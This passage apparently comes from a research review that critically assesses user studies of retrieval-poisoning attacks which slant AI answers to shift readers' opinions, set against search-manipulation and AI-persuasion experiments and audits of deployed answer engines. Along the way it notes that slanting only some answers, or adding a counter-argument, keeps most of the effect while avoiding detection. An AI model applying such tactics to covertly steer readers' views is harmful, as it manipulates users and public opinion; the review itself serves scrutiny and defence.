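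The abstract of *FlippedRAG* describes "a notable 20% shift in user cognition". The 20% appears to be the average of the three differences, 1.2 points, divided by the 6-point width of the 1-to-7 scale. It doesn't mean that a fifth of the participants changed their minds. Medical aid in dying accounts for more than half of the total difference, and without that topic the average would be 0.78 points, or 13% of the scale.

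A difference of 20% is surprisingly large compared with the change in the answers. Across all of the paper's experiments, the attack moved answers by an average of about 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 2, or roughly 21% of the scale. The two scales don't measure quite the same thing, but readers' opinions would normally move less than the answers, because readers have other knowledge to draw on. The study may have used topics on which the attack worked unusually well, or a small sample may have exaggerated the effect. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose the three topics or how far the answers on them shifted.

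If the attack succeeded on all three, the 20% figure estimates the effect on people who read successfully steered answers. An attacker who succeeds on about half of topics should expect a smaller average effect on the public.

### One step on vegetarianism and space

The *Topic-FlipRAG* study is similar but gives more detail about how people used the service. Its 54 college students, 29 men and 25 women, each had three exchanges with the system on each topic. Gong and colleagues poisoned documents that supported people becoming vegetarian and documents that opposed humans colonising space. They converted the seven-point ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, on which each step is about 0.17.

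On vegetarianism, the average was 0.45 in the clean group and 0.61 in the poisoned group. On space, it was 0.76 in the clean group and 0.59 in the poisoned group. Both times, the poisoned group's average was about one step closer to the attacker's side. The poisoned group still supported colonising space, but less strongly than the clean group.

The paper gives no standard deviations or significance tests for these averages. As a rough guide, the standard deviations of the ratings in *FlippedRAG* were between about 0.18 and 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the standard deviation in this study were 0.2, the interval for vegetarianism would be about 0.05 to 0.27. If it were 0.3, the interval would run from just below 0 to 0.32. The intervals for space would be about 0.01 higher. The results are encouraging for an attacker but may be no more certain than the weakest result in *FlippedRAG*.

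In both studies, the attacker targeted opposite stances on the two topics, which helps rule out a general tendency to give high ratings as the explanation. A group with that tendency would have rated both vegetarianism and space colonisation higher, but the poisoned group rated one topic higher and the other lower, as the attacker intended.

### Groups that may have differed from the start

Neither study recorded people's opinions before they used the service. Gong and colleagues say the poisoned answers nudged people's opinions on space towards neutrality, but they observed a difference between two groups, and some of that difference may have existed beforehand.

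Random assignment makes large initial differences between the groups unlikely, and the intervals already allow for the chance differences that remain. However, neither paper says that the researchers assigned participants at random, only that they divided or split them. In *FlippedRAG*, one group also used the service before the poisoning and the other after it. If one group came mainly from one department, or if a topic was in the news while the second group took part, the intervals would be too narrow.

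The three *FlippedRAG* targets happen to align politically, so a group with more business-friendly and socially conservative members might favour genetically modified crops, oppose a higher corporate tax and oppose medical aid in dying without reading any poisoned answers. On the crops, the groups' total ratings differ by only 18 points, which could happen if nine people started out two points more favourable. On medical aid in dying, the difference is 55 points, so about 14 of the 27 people would have had to start out four points more opposed. A chance difference between the groups is a much less plausible explanation for that result.

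A first rating would have shown whether the groups started out alike and made the estimate more precise. If $r$ is the correlation between people's ratings before and after, adjusting for the first rating multiplies the number of participants needed by roughly $1-r^2$. With a correlation of 0.8, a study needs about 36% as many people.

### Why small studies report large effects

With 27 people per group, a standardised difference must be at least about 0.55 to be statistically significant. If the true difference is 0.3, which could still matter in an election, only about one in five studies of this size would yield a significant result, and the difference measured in each of those would be at least 1.8 times the true one. If researchers are more likely to publish significant results, the published figures will be too high on average.

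The direction of the effect is better supported than its size. The three studies with written answers report shifts towards the target on all seven topics. These aren't seven independent results, because each participant rated two or three topics, and overlapping teams designed the studies to demonstrate their own attacks. But the consistency makes it fairly unlikely that poisoned answers have no immediate effect.

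Reliably detecting a shift of half a point would require a study several times larger. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an 80% chance of a significant result would require about 140 people per group, or about 50 if the analysis adjusts for a first rating that correlates at 0.8 with the second. The study should also include more than two or three topics, since adding participants doesn't show whether the effect extends to other controversies.

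The results may depend on who the participants were as well as how many took part. Students may be more used to chatbots than the general public and may trust them more or less. The papers don't say where the participants lived. If the researchers recruited them near Wuhan, few may have had firm opinions on Joe Biden's record or corporate income tax in the United States, and loosely held opinions are probably easier to change. A voter who has supported one party for thirty years might hardly react to the same answers.

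### What the average shift in *DiscourseFlip* covers

*DiscourseFlip* has the best design of these studies. Gong and colleagues randomly assigned 81 college students to three groups. The reported percentages are consistent with 27 students per group. Group A used a clean system, and group B used a poisoned one. Both groups rated their opinions before and after four exchanges on each topic. Group C also used the poisoned system but had to judge whether someone had manipulated the answers.

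In group B, 14 of 27 participants (51.85%) moved towards the attacker's side. The paper gives the average shift as 22.57% for Joe Biden and 23.72% for LeBron James, but does not make clear whether these averages cover all 27 participants or only those who moved towards the attacker's side.

Arithmetic suggests an answer. On a seven-point scale, a person can move only by whole steps, each worth one sixth of the scale, or 16.7%. If 14 people moved a total of 19 steps on the first topic and 20 on the second, their averages would be

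$$\frac{19}{14\times 6}=22.6\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{20}{14\times 6}=23.8\%$$

which nearly match the reported figures. Over 27 people, the closest possible averages are 22.8% and 23.5%, which fit less well. None of these matches is exact, and the 51.85% may combine both topics, so this is an inference. But the averages probably describe only the people who moved in the desired direction.

If so, we can learn little about the attack from them. Anybody who moved towards the target must have moved by at least one step, so this kind of average can't fall below 16.7%, even if every movement is random. If nine people moved one step and five moved two, the average would be 22.6%.

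The average for the whole group is more informative. If the other 13 people didn't move, it would be about 12% on both topics, or 0.7 points on the seven-point scale. If six of the 13 moved one step away from the target, it would be about 8% on the first topic. Both figures are well below the 24% average change that the paper's introduction reports.

The effect of the attack is the change in group B minus the change in group A. Gong and colleagues describe group A's opinions as largely stable, with natural variation, but give no figures for them in the text. If four people in group A moved towards the target, the contrast with 14 in group B would be strong evidence of an effect, but if nine did, the difference could easily be due to chance. The 51.85% is also imprecise on its own, because with a group of 27 the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 69%.

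The number of altered answers each participant read is also unclear. In the paper's main experiments, poisoning shifted the stance of only a minority of answers on political topics. If participants chose their own questions and the attack worked about as well in the user study, many would have read only one altered answer out of four, and some would have read none. The effect on people who read several altered answers could then be larger than the group average. If the researchers instead selected questions for which the attack worked, the group average would overstate the attack's effect on ordinary users.

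### Whether readers noticed

The introduction to *DiscourseFlip* reports that over 85% of participants either saw no manipulation or named the wrong target, and the paper calls the attack "largely imperceptible" to users. The results for group C show that that percentage combines two very different reactions.

| Judgement in group C | Joe Biden | LeBron James | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw manipulation and named the target | 22% | 7% | 15% |
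| Saw manipulation but named something else | 52% | 41% | 46% |
| Saw nothing unusual | 26% | 52% | 39% |

Of the 27 participants, 20 (74%) thought that somebody had manipulated the answers on Joe Biden, and 13 (48%) thought so for LeBron James. Although they suspected manipulation, most of them didn't recognize whom it was aimed at, which may be enough for the attacker.

Some participants counted as wrong may have been partly right. DiscourseFlip works by slanting answers about subjects connected with its main target. A participant who thought an answer about one of Joe Biden's laws was unfairly negative might have correctly identified a slanted answer, but the study would count this as naming something else. Scoring each answer separately would show whether participants could tell altered answers from unaltered ones.

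The 74% is not good evidence that people can detect the attack, either. The researchers had asked group C to look for manipulation, and people who look for it will sometimes find it in ordinary answers. Detecting the attack means suspecting manipulation more often when it is there. If 70% of people using a clean system also suspected something about Joe Biden, group C could hardly tell the difference, but if only 20% did, group C was quite good at it. The study had no group that used the clean system and answered this question, so its results fit either interpretation.

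Ordinary users aren't told to look for manipulation, so they would probably notice less of it than group C did. The study can't show how much less, because group B, whose task was closer to ordinary use, gave only opinions.

Noticing that an answer is slanted may also protect readers less than one might expect. They might discount the answer or check another source, but they might still remember its best argument. Group C didn't rate their own opinions, so the study doesn't show whether suspicious readers were harder to influence. Researchers could find out by asking the same people for their opinion and then whether they suspected manipulation, so that the question about manipulation doesn't affect the opinion.

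### Guessing what the study is about

Participants sometimes guess what researchers hope to find and, often unintentionally, help them find it. Chen et al. and Gong et al. hid the purpose of their studies from participants, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Someone who has just asked a service about vegetarianism and then has to rate vegetarianism can guess that the two are connected.

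Comparing groups doesn't completely cancel out the effect of participants guessing which opinion the study expects. The clean group reads balanced answers, so only the poisoned group gets a hint about that opinion, from the one-sided answers it reads. Some participants in the poisoned group might try to be helpful by giving the rating that seems to follow from what they read, whatever they privately think. Others might resent the pressure and rate the topic the other way.

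A first rating is valuable, but it makes the study's purpose easier to guess, because being asked the same question twice suggests that the researchers are looking for a change. It can also make people reluctant to appear inconsistent, which would hide a real effect. Researchers can limit these problems by placing the topic among a dozen unrelated ones or by collecting the first ratings a week earlier. They can also ask only half of each group for a first rating to check whether it makes a difference, and ask everyone at the end what they thought the study was about.

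### How long the effect lasts, and what debriefing can undo

All of these studies measured opinions immediately after people read the material, when the arguments were still fresh and ratings may have partly reflected which ones came to mind first. It is therefore unclear whether the changes in opinion lasted even until the next day. A second rating after a week or a month, as in some larger persuasion trials, would help to show whether they persist.

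In daily life, people also hear from friends, newspapers and other websites, which might quickly correct a view formed from three or four answers. But someone who relies on the same poisoned system for months would read many more slanted answers than any participant did. The studies don't show whether repeated exposure adds to the effect or whether most of it comes from the first answer. They also don't show whether a one-point change on a scale affects what people do, such as how they vote or what they eat.

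After the *FlippedRAG* study, Chen and colleagues explained to both groups how the attack worked and offered to show the clean system's original answers to anyone who asked. This is good practice, and an ethics board had approved the study, but it may not have returned people to their earlier opinions. Learning that an attacker had chosen which documents the system retrieved gives participants reason to doubt that the answer was balanced. Explaining the attack doesn't refute the arguments in the answer, which may well be sound, or supply the ones it left out.

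The researchers didn't report participants' opinions after the explanation. A further rating at that point would have been useful because an operator who discovers poisoned documents may be able to identify and notify the users who received affected answers. The operator could send a warning alone or include the missing arguments. Testing both on participants would show how much of the effect each one reverses.

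## Larger experiments on biased search results, answer boxes and chatbots

The small studies with poisoned systems reported shifts in readers' opinions of around 20% of the rating scale. Much larger experiments on biased search results, answer boxes and chatbots help to show whether that figure is plausible. None of them used a poisoned corpus, but their participants also saw material that leaned one way.

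The studies use different scales, so the useful comparison is the shift as a share of the scale's width:

$$\text{share}=\frac{M_{\text{biased}}-M_{\text{neutral}}}{\text{highest rating}-\text{lowest rating}}$$

$M$ is a group's average rating after the experiment. Many researchers push two groups in opposite directions. The difference between the groups' averages then includes both shifts, so half of it estimates the effect of one. If the groups end up 3 points apart on a scale from −5 to +5, each has moved about 1.5 points, or 15% of the scale's width.

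### Biased search rankings

In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact on the outcomes of elections*, Epstein and Robertson (2015) changed only the order of search results. Participants read short biographies of two candidates and said whom they would vote for. They then spent up to 15 minutes using a mock search engine with 30 real results on five pages. One group saw the results favouring one candidate first, another saw the reverse order, and a control group saw a mixture. Afterwards everyone rated the candidates again.

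The first three experiments each had 102 participants from the San Diego area and used the 2010 Australian election so that participants would not have firm views. On a scale from −5 to +5, the two groups shown biased results moved 2.6 to 4.4 points apart. In an online repeat with 2,100 Americans, they moved 3.03 points apart, so the bias shifted each group by about 15% of the scale. The researchers had placed one contrary result third on the list to make the bias less obvious, and 91% of participants showed no sign of noticing the bias.

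The last experiment took place during India's 2014 general election, with 2,150 voters who had not yet voted. These participants knew the three main candidates well, and the effect was much smaller. Their stated likelihood of voting for the candidate favoured by their search rankings rose by 0.16 to 0.33 points. Compared with the groups whose rankings favoured another candidate, the difference was 2% to 4% of the scale.

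In all these experiments, participants could still click through to pages supporting the other side. If a retrieval-augmented system leaves a document out of its top few results, readers can't reach it without searching elsewhere.

### What the headline percentages count

Epstein and Robertson's headline numbers are larger because they use a measure called vote manipulation power (VMP). If $x$ people in the biased groups favoured the promoted candidate before the search and $x'$ did afterwards,

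$$\text{VMP}=\frac{x'-x}{x}$$

In the online experiment, the number of participants who supported the promoted candidate rose from 701 to 961. This gives a VMP of 37.1%, because VMP is the increase divided by the number who already supported that candidate, about half the participants in the two biased groups. The net gain was 18.6% of all 1,400 participants in those groups.

In *Watching the watchers*, Zweig objects that this measure adds up manipulations in favour of opposing candidates, although a real search engine would favour only one. Zweig is right that a VMP of 37% doesn't mean 37% of undecided voters changed sides, but the figure is a fair estimate of the change in the winning margin. If voters start evenly divided and 18.6% of them switch from one candidate to the other, the margin grows by about 37 points.

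With three candidates, the VMP is hard to interpret, and Zweig shows that it can exceed 100%. In India, the VMP was 10.6%, but the net gain was 77 people out of 2,150, or 3.6%. The net gain for individual candidates was between 2% and 4%.

Two other widely quoted figures deserve more caution. Epstein and Robertson raised the Indian VMP to 19.8% by excluding 56 people who had moved away from the promoted candidate, a step that would make almost any treatment look stronger. Zweig traces the paper's claim of "20% or more" to this adjusted figure. The 80% figure comes from moderate Republicans in the American experiment, one of many subgroups the researchers examined. Its confidence interval runs from 62.5% to 97.5%, and checking enough small groups will turn up a few extreme values by chance.

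### Replications and warnings

Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, repeated the experiment with the 2015 British election. They randomly assigned 3,600 people to see no warning, a banner saying which candidate the results favoured, or the banner plus a label on every result.

| Warning | VMP | Distance between the biased groups | Share of scale, one direction |
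|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 2.71 points | 14% |
| Banner | 22.1% | 1.70 points | 8.5% |
| Banner and labels | 13.8% | 0.75 points | 4% |

Without a warning, the result closely matched the earlier one. The detailed warning reduced the effect on the rating scale by almost three quarters, and people who saw it spent more time on lower-ranked results. Only alternating the results between the candidates eliminated the effect. This supports the idea behind a stance quota, although both warnings and quotas require someone to know which side each document takes.

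Among people who saw no warning, those who noticed the bias moved further towards the favoured candidate than those who didn't (a VMP of 67.9%, compared with 36.8%). With a warning, this difference disappeared or reversed. The researchers suggest elsewhere that people trust rankings so much that they take the bias as a sign of quality. But the experiment didn't assign who would notice the bias, and those who did may have read more of the slanted pages.

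*Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) extended the method from candidates to issues in three further experiments, with 1,137 Americans who said they had no strong beliefs about the topic. Biased rankings moved opinions by 0.96 points on whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, 1.21 on fracking and 0.93 on whether people are born gay, again on an 11-point scale. These shifts are 9% to 12% of the scale's width. The paper's headline figures of 17.8% to 30.9% come from the same kind of calculation as VMP.

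Epstein and Li collected their data in 2016, when fewer people had thought about AI. Epstein worked on all of these studies, so they are less independent than the same number of studies by separate teams. Still, the effect on people without firm opinions was fairly consistent, at 9% to 15% of the scale across the Australian and British election material and the three issues.

### Answer boxes and spoken answers

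An answer box shows one reply above the search results, and a voice assistant gives one reply with no list, so both are closer to a chatbot than a ranking is. Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested both in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, which reports three experiments on 1,736 Americans, using Australian candidates whom few participants knew.

In the first experiment (421 people), the search results were already biased, and adding an answer box with the same bias made little difference. Preferences moved by 1.96 points without the box and 1.89 with it. In the second (177 people), the results were balanced and only the box was biased. Preferences moved by 0.89 points, or 9% of the scale, but participants' ratings of how likeable and trustworthy the candidates were did not change significantly. The box contained little information beyond calling one candidate "the better candidate", so some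 people may have been repeating a recommendation about a race they didn't care about.

In the third experiment, 1,138 people chose questions from a list and heard answers from an imitation of Amazon's Alexa.

| Answers heard | Shift towards the favoured candidate | Share of scale | Noticed bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.09 points | 11% | 5% |
| Four, all biased | 2.42 points | 24% | 24% |
| Four, one favouring the opponent | 1.48 points | 15% | 5% |
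| Six, all biased | 2.46 points | 25% | 41% |
| Six, one favouring the opponent | 2.06 points | 21% | 7% |

Four answers had more than twice the effect of one, but six had only slightly more effect than four. Including a single answer for the other side greatly reduced the number of people who noticed the bias, while most of the effect remained. An attacker who steers only some of a system's answers might therefore get much of the benefit with less risk of discovery.

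These are the largest effects on an ordinary sample in this group of studies, and the set-up helps to explain them. Participants knew almost nothing about the candidates beyond a biography of about 120 words. The researchers also used nearly identical answers for both sides and swapped the names, so the favoured candidate always wanted closer ties with the United States and the opponent always wanted more trade with Russia and China. The two versions can hardly both have been accurate, and an attacker who sticks to the truth can't always find facts that suit the audience so well.

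### AI summaries and AI search

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, ran the experiment that most resembles a steered retrieval-augmented answer. They showed 2,004 Americans a mock search page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had four results on benefits, four on harms and four that were neutral. Some participants also saw a 100-word AI summary that mentioned only the benefits or only the harms. The summary drew only on the results below it, so it added emphasis but no new information.

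Compared with people who saw no summary, those who saw the benefits were 0.375 points more favourable and those who saw the harms were 0.398 points less favourable. These differences are 6% to 7% of the width of the seven-point scale. The standardised differences were 0.25 and 0.27, both less than half the smallest in the *FlippedRAG* user study (0.58).

Summaries of harms also lowered people's support for related policies and their willingness to use the product, while summaries of benefits had no clear effect on either. A summary at the top of the page moved attitudes somewhat more than one in the middle. Summaries of benefits had a larger effect on people who trusted AI more or knew less about the topic.

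This was a weak treatment in some respects. Participants typically finished the whole study in under five minutes, couldn't click on the results, and could find the missing arguments on the same page. A chatbot answer that replaces the page might have a larger effect. But participants also rated the topic right after seeing a page they hadn't chosen to look up.

People can also bias what they see through the questions they choose. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, compared conversational AI search with ordinary web search on disputed policies. People using the AI asked more questions that favoured their existing view, and an AI whose answers supported that view strengthened this tendency. The main concern here is that people become more entrenched, rather than that an attacker moves them to the other side. A poisoned system might most easily influence people who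 already lean its way, and change few minds.

### Chatbots that take a side

Unlike a search page, a chatbot can respond to objections. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher and colleagues (2024) had about 300 Democrats and Republicans talk with a liberal, conservative or neutral model without telling them its leaning. Participants gave opinions on unfamiliar political topics in one task and divided a city's money among public services in another. Their opinions and decisions moved towards the biased model's side, even when they supported the opposite party. This is evidence that a chatbot can influence people who haven't been told it is biased, but the sample is modest and the study measured only the immediate effect.

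The trials published in late 2025 were much larger. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned voters to talk with a model that supported one of two leading candidates. They tested 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles. The conversations lasted a few rounds, and participants rated the candidates from 0 to 100.

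In the United States, the model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the model supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved about 10 points. Even the smaller effects are larger than those of typical video advertisements. The American figures resemble the Indian search result, and in both cases people already knew the candidates and were hearing about them from many other sources.

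Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 707 British political issues, with 76,977 participants. A conversation moved attitudes by about 9 points out of 100 on average across the conditions tested. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of settings would move people by about 16 points on average, and those who disagreed at the start by about 26.

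Extra training for persuasion increased persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and different instructions by as much as 27%. Both mattered more than the size of the model or tailoring the argument to the individual. A newer model therefore isn't necessarily more persuasive in ordinary use, but someone who controls its training or instructions can make it more persuasive. An attacker who can only add documents can't change the model's training or instructions.

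*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured behaviour as well as attitudes, and found that conversations with AI had sizeable effects on actions such as signing a petition. Signing a petition is more demanding than moving a slider to report an attitude, but much easier than changing a vote.

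*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared human-made video adverts of 30 to 60 seconds with chatbot conversations that could last up to 500 seconds. Part of any advantage for chatbots in such a design may come from the extra time people spend with the argument.

### What dense factual argument contributed

Hackenburg and colleagues found that models persuaded mainly by supplying a lot of relevant information. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence produced the 27% gain over a basic instruction to be persuasive. Across all conditions, the number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect. This is a correlation, and prompts that produce more facts may change other things too, but the experiment with instructions supports the same conclusion.

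Lin and colleagues also found that their models relied more on facts and evidence than on psychological tricks. This makes the steering of retrieved documents more worrying, because a system that is given five one-sided but well-sourced articles has plenty of facts to pass on and doesn't need any skill at manipulation.

Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. However, Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the models were equally persuasive whether their claims were true or false. If that also holds for retrieved answers, an attacker would lose little persuasiveness by using only accurate documents.

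### How much remained a month later

The two large chatbot trials measured opinions again after the session, but none of the search, answer-box or AI-summary experiments did. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month, and Lin and colleagues found that roughly a third remained after more than a month.

If a shift of 20% of the scale faded at the same rate, about 7% or 8% of the scale would remain. This is only a guide, since someone who reads a short answer has less to remember than someone who argued with a chatbot for several minutes. But it shows why a rating taken right after reading is a poor estimate of what somebody will think on election day.

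### The effects on one scale

The table gives the average shift in one direction. "None" means that the researchers did not measure opinions again later.

| Study | People | What they used | Share of scale | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and Robertson, United States | 2,100 | Biased rankings, unfamiliar candidates | 15% | None |
| Epstein and Robertson, India | 2,150 | Biased rankings, familiar candidates | 2–4% | None |
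| Epstein, Robertson and colleagues | 1,200 | Biased rankings, no warning | 14% | None |
| Epstein and Li | 1,137 | Biased rankings on issues | 9–12% | None |
| Epstein, Lee and colleagues | 177 | Biased answer box, balanced results | 9% | None |
| Epstein, Lee and colleagues | 1,138 | One to six spoken answers | 11–25% | None |
| Xu and colleagues | 2,004 | One-sided AI summary, balanced results | 6–7%, on a seven-point scale | None |
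| Lin and colleagues, United States | 2,306 | Conversation supporting a candidate | 1.5–4% | About a third left after a month |
| Lin and colleagues, Canada and Poland | 3,648 | Conversation supporting a candidate | About 10% | About a third left after a month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977 | Conversation about an issue | 9% on average, 16% at most | 36–42% left after a month |

A shift of 20% is possible but near the top of the range. Shifts that large took either several one-sided answers about unknown politicians or a chatbot optimised for persuasion talking to people who disagreed with it. The poisoned-system results for genetically modified organisms (11%), corporate tax (15%), and vegetarianism and space (16% to 17%) are high but believable for people without firm views. The 34% difference on medical aid in dying is larger than any in the table, which is a good reason to suspect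 that the small sample exaggerated it.

### Why the effects differ

The clearest pattern is that people are easier to sway when they know little about the subject. In the American ranking experiment, VMP was 38.7% among people who knew little about the candidates and 19.3% among those who knew more. But familiarity doesn't fully explain the effect. Epstein and Li's participants rated their familiarity with arguments about sexual orientation at 7.3 out of 10, compared with 3.1 for AI, yet the shift was almost the same for both topics. The researchers had excluded people with strong beliefs from both experiments, so lack of commitment may matter more than lack of knowledge.

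The amount of material also matters. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. In *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin* (2026), people's own messages moved further towards the AI's position with each round, though more slowly on political topics than on others.

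The chatbots in the large trials also had instructions to persuade, whereas an ordinary retrieval-augmented system is instructed to answer a question and gets its slant only from its documents. Xu and colleagues' summaries are the better guide to a single answer from such a system, and they had one of the smaller effects. A long conversation with a poisoned system would probably have an effect somewhere between that of a summary and that of a chatbot instructed to persuade, but no study in the table tested this directly.

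### Reasons to expect smaller effects outside the laboratory

Participants in these experiments had to pay attention. For example, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) required at least three exchanges with the chatbot. Ordinary users can stop reading after one sentence, and many would never ask about the attacker's topic. Those who do ask may word the question in a way that retrieves none of the poisoned documents.

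They also see other sources, and the experiments on Indian and American elections suggest that these sources and existing loyalties can shrink an effect to a few per cent of the scale.

Suspicion also makes people harder to persuade. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 people talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, and the chatbot persuaded them less if they had read that it was politically biased. The 2026 study of AI literacy found that even a general warning before the conversation offered some protection. Unlike the labels on search results, such a warning doesn't depend on anyone detecting the bias. It might also make people discount accurate answers, which would be a real drawback for a service that is usually right.

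### Reasons to expect larger effects

Repeated exposure may strengthen the effect. In *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* (2025), an experiment with 202 people in the biased groups, VMP rose from 14.3% after one biased search to 22.6% after three. The spoken-answer results suggest that the gains level off, but repetition could still matter a great deal if it renews an effect that would otherwise fade within weeks.

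People may also be less guarded with a service they use every day. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants in Lin and colleagues' trials knew the AI would try to persuade them. Readers of a poisoned answer don't know it is meant to persuade them, and may take it for a neutral summary. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) found that Americans trusted AI search less than ordinary search on average, but that adding references increased their trust, even when they were wrong. A steered answer can have genuine references, which should make it at least as convincing as an answer with wrong ones.

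Finally, a small effect on each person can add up. Epstein, Lee and colleagues imagine an election with 150 million voters in which a tenth are undecided and rely on biased answers. Using their answer-box result, they calculate that 2.9 million votes would change. With the net gain from the Indian experiment (3.6%), the figure would be about 540,000, still enough to decide a close election. But both calculations assume that all 15 million undecided voters get the biased answer. The owner of a search engine could arrange that, whereas someone planting documents would have to get them retrieved for millions of differently worded questions.

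## What has been observed in deployed answer engines

Nobody has publicly confirmed a case in which planted documents shifted a deployed service's stance across a whole topic. Auditors have found lopsided sources, journalists have documented a well-funded campaign to change chatbots' answers, and field tests show that new pages can enter those answers within days. But nobody has published a measurement linking a campaign to a change in which side the answers take.

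### News sources on political questions

The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, put news questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown above search results. According to IPPR's *ChatGPT draws more on GB News, Al Jazeera, and Marie Claire*, ChatGPT used the left-leaning Guardian in 58% of its responses, the right-leaning Telegraph in 4% and the Daily Mail in none. Neither ChatGPT nor Gemini used the BBC. In *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*, Tobitt (2026) reports from the same research that, on average, 34% of each tool's citations of journalism went to a single outlet.

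Citations can also lean right. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) examined 287 answers that an Icelandic public information service wrote after searching the web. Of the 153 references to news outlets with known audiences, 57% were to outlets whose audiences lean right. None of the answers cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source. An outlet's audience is only a rough guide to the slant of a particular article.

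Some sources are missing from answers because their publishers opted out, not because of anything a campaigner did. In December 2025, Grossman, Smith and colleagues ran 11,500 queries through Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash (*How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, 2026). Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including the BBC, the New York Times and Reuters, although the other two services each used them for at least 20 queries. All 21 had told Google not to use their pages for Gemini.

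A service may also inherit a political lean from the search engine behind it. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) cites earlier audits in which ordinary Google results favoured left-leaning outlets.

Measuring political lean is difficult because most websites have no rating. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) reports that a widely used media bias database covered only 18.7% of the sources in AI Overviews. Auditors also need to decide what an unbiased result would look like, and a service could match one benchmark but miss others. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) compares results returned before elections with three benchmarks: media consumption, polls and votes in the previous election.

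### State-aligned media

Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek 15 questions about the war in Ukraine in each of five languages. The study was for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a group that studies extremism and disinformation. About 18% of the 300 responses cited sources linked to the Russian state.

The user's wording made a large difference. Such sources appeared in 11% of responses to neutral questions, 18% of responses to questions that assumed a pro-Russian view, and 24% of responses to requests for material supporting one. There were 100 responses of each type but only five underlying questions, so the percentages are less certain than the number of responses suggests. Still, users' wording can apparently change which sources they get, even when the content on the web stays the same.

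Only two links in the test led to the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites that earlier researchers had suspected of publishing in bulk to influence chatbots. Maristany de las Casas concludes that the available data can't show whether such influence is happening on a large scale.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American advocacy think tank, reports a much higher figure. FDD (2026) asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about 180 questions on three conflicts in October and November 2025, and found what it calls state-aligned propaganda in 57% of responses. Its definition includes Al Jazeera and Turkey's Anadolu Agency, and every prompt ended with a request for sources. The two rates therefore measure different things, and the gap between them is not evidence of a trend.

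In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested six chatbots and four search engines, mainly on false stories. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that AI answers and search results linked to state-controlled and state-aligned sites at largely similar rates. Much of the exposure to these sites may therefore come from what web searches return rather than from a weakness specific to chatbots.

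### Whether answers take their sources' side

None of these citation rates shows which side an answer took, because a chatbot can cite a government's news agency to disagree with it.

Grossman and colleagues included 1,000 debate questions in their study, such as whether countries should restrict meat consumption to reduce global warming. Of the AI Overviews, 33.4% opened with a yes or a no, compared with 5.6% of Gemini's answers. Google runs both services, so one company's products can differ greatly in how often they take a side. The paper doesn't report which side the answers took or whether their sources agreed.

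The study does show that an answer's text depends on its sources. Trivial edits to a question, such as removing a question mark, often led the services to retrieve different pages. The more the pages changed, the more the wording of the answer changed, with a correlation of 0.62 for AI Overviews and 0.55 for Gemini. Two answers can use different words and still take the same side, so this is only indirect evidence about stance.

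Other evidence suggests that summaries lose some of a source's slant. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) tested summaries of political articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, and found that summarising reduced political bias. But summarising, like neutral rewriting used as a defence, can't restore arguments that the articles left out.

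The developer's choices also affect the stance of answers. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared six deployed systems on topics including abortion and Catalan independence. The systems behaved very differently, and Grok accommodated conservative users while giving liberals centrist answers. Someone who saw only Grok's answers to conservatives might wrongly suspect tampering with the sources.

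Governments can also influence answers without targeting a chatbot. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government and leaders in Chinese than in English. The researchers attribute the difference to the state's control of Chinese-language media, and found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom.

### A documented campaign about Gaza

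The clearest documented attempt to steer answers on a contested topic concerns the war in Gaza. According to filings with the US Department of Justice cited in YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan to manipulate* (2026), Israel hired Clock Tower X, the firm of American political strategist Brad Parscale, for work that included "GPT framing results on GPT conversations".

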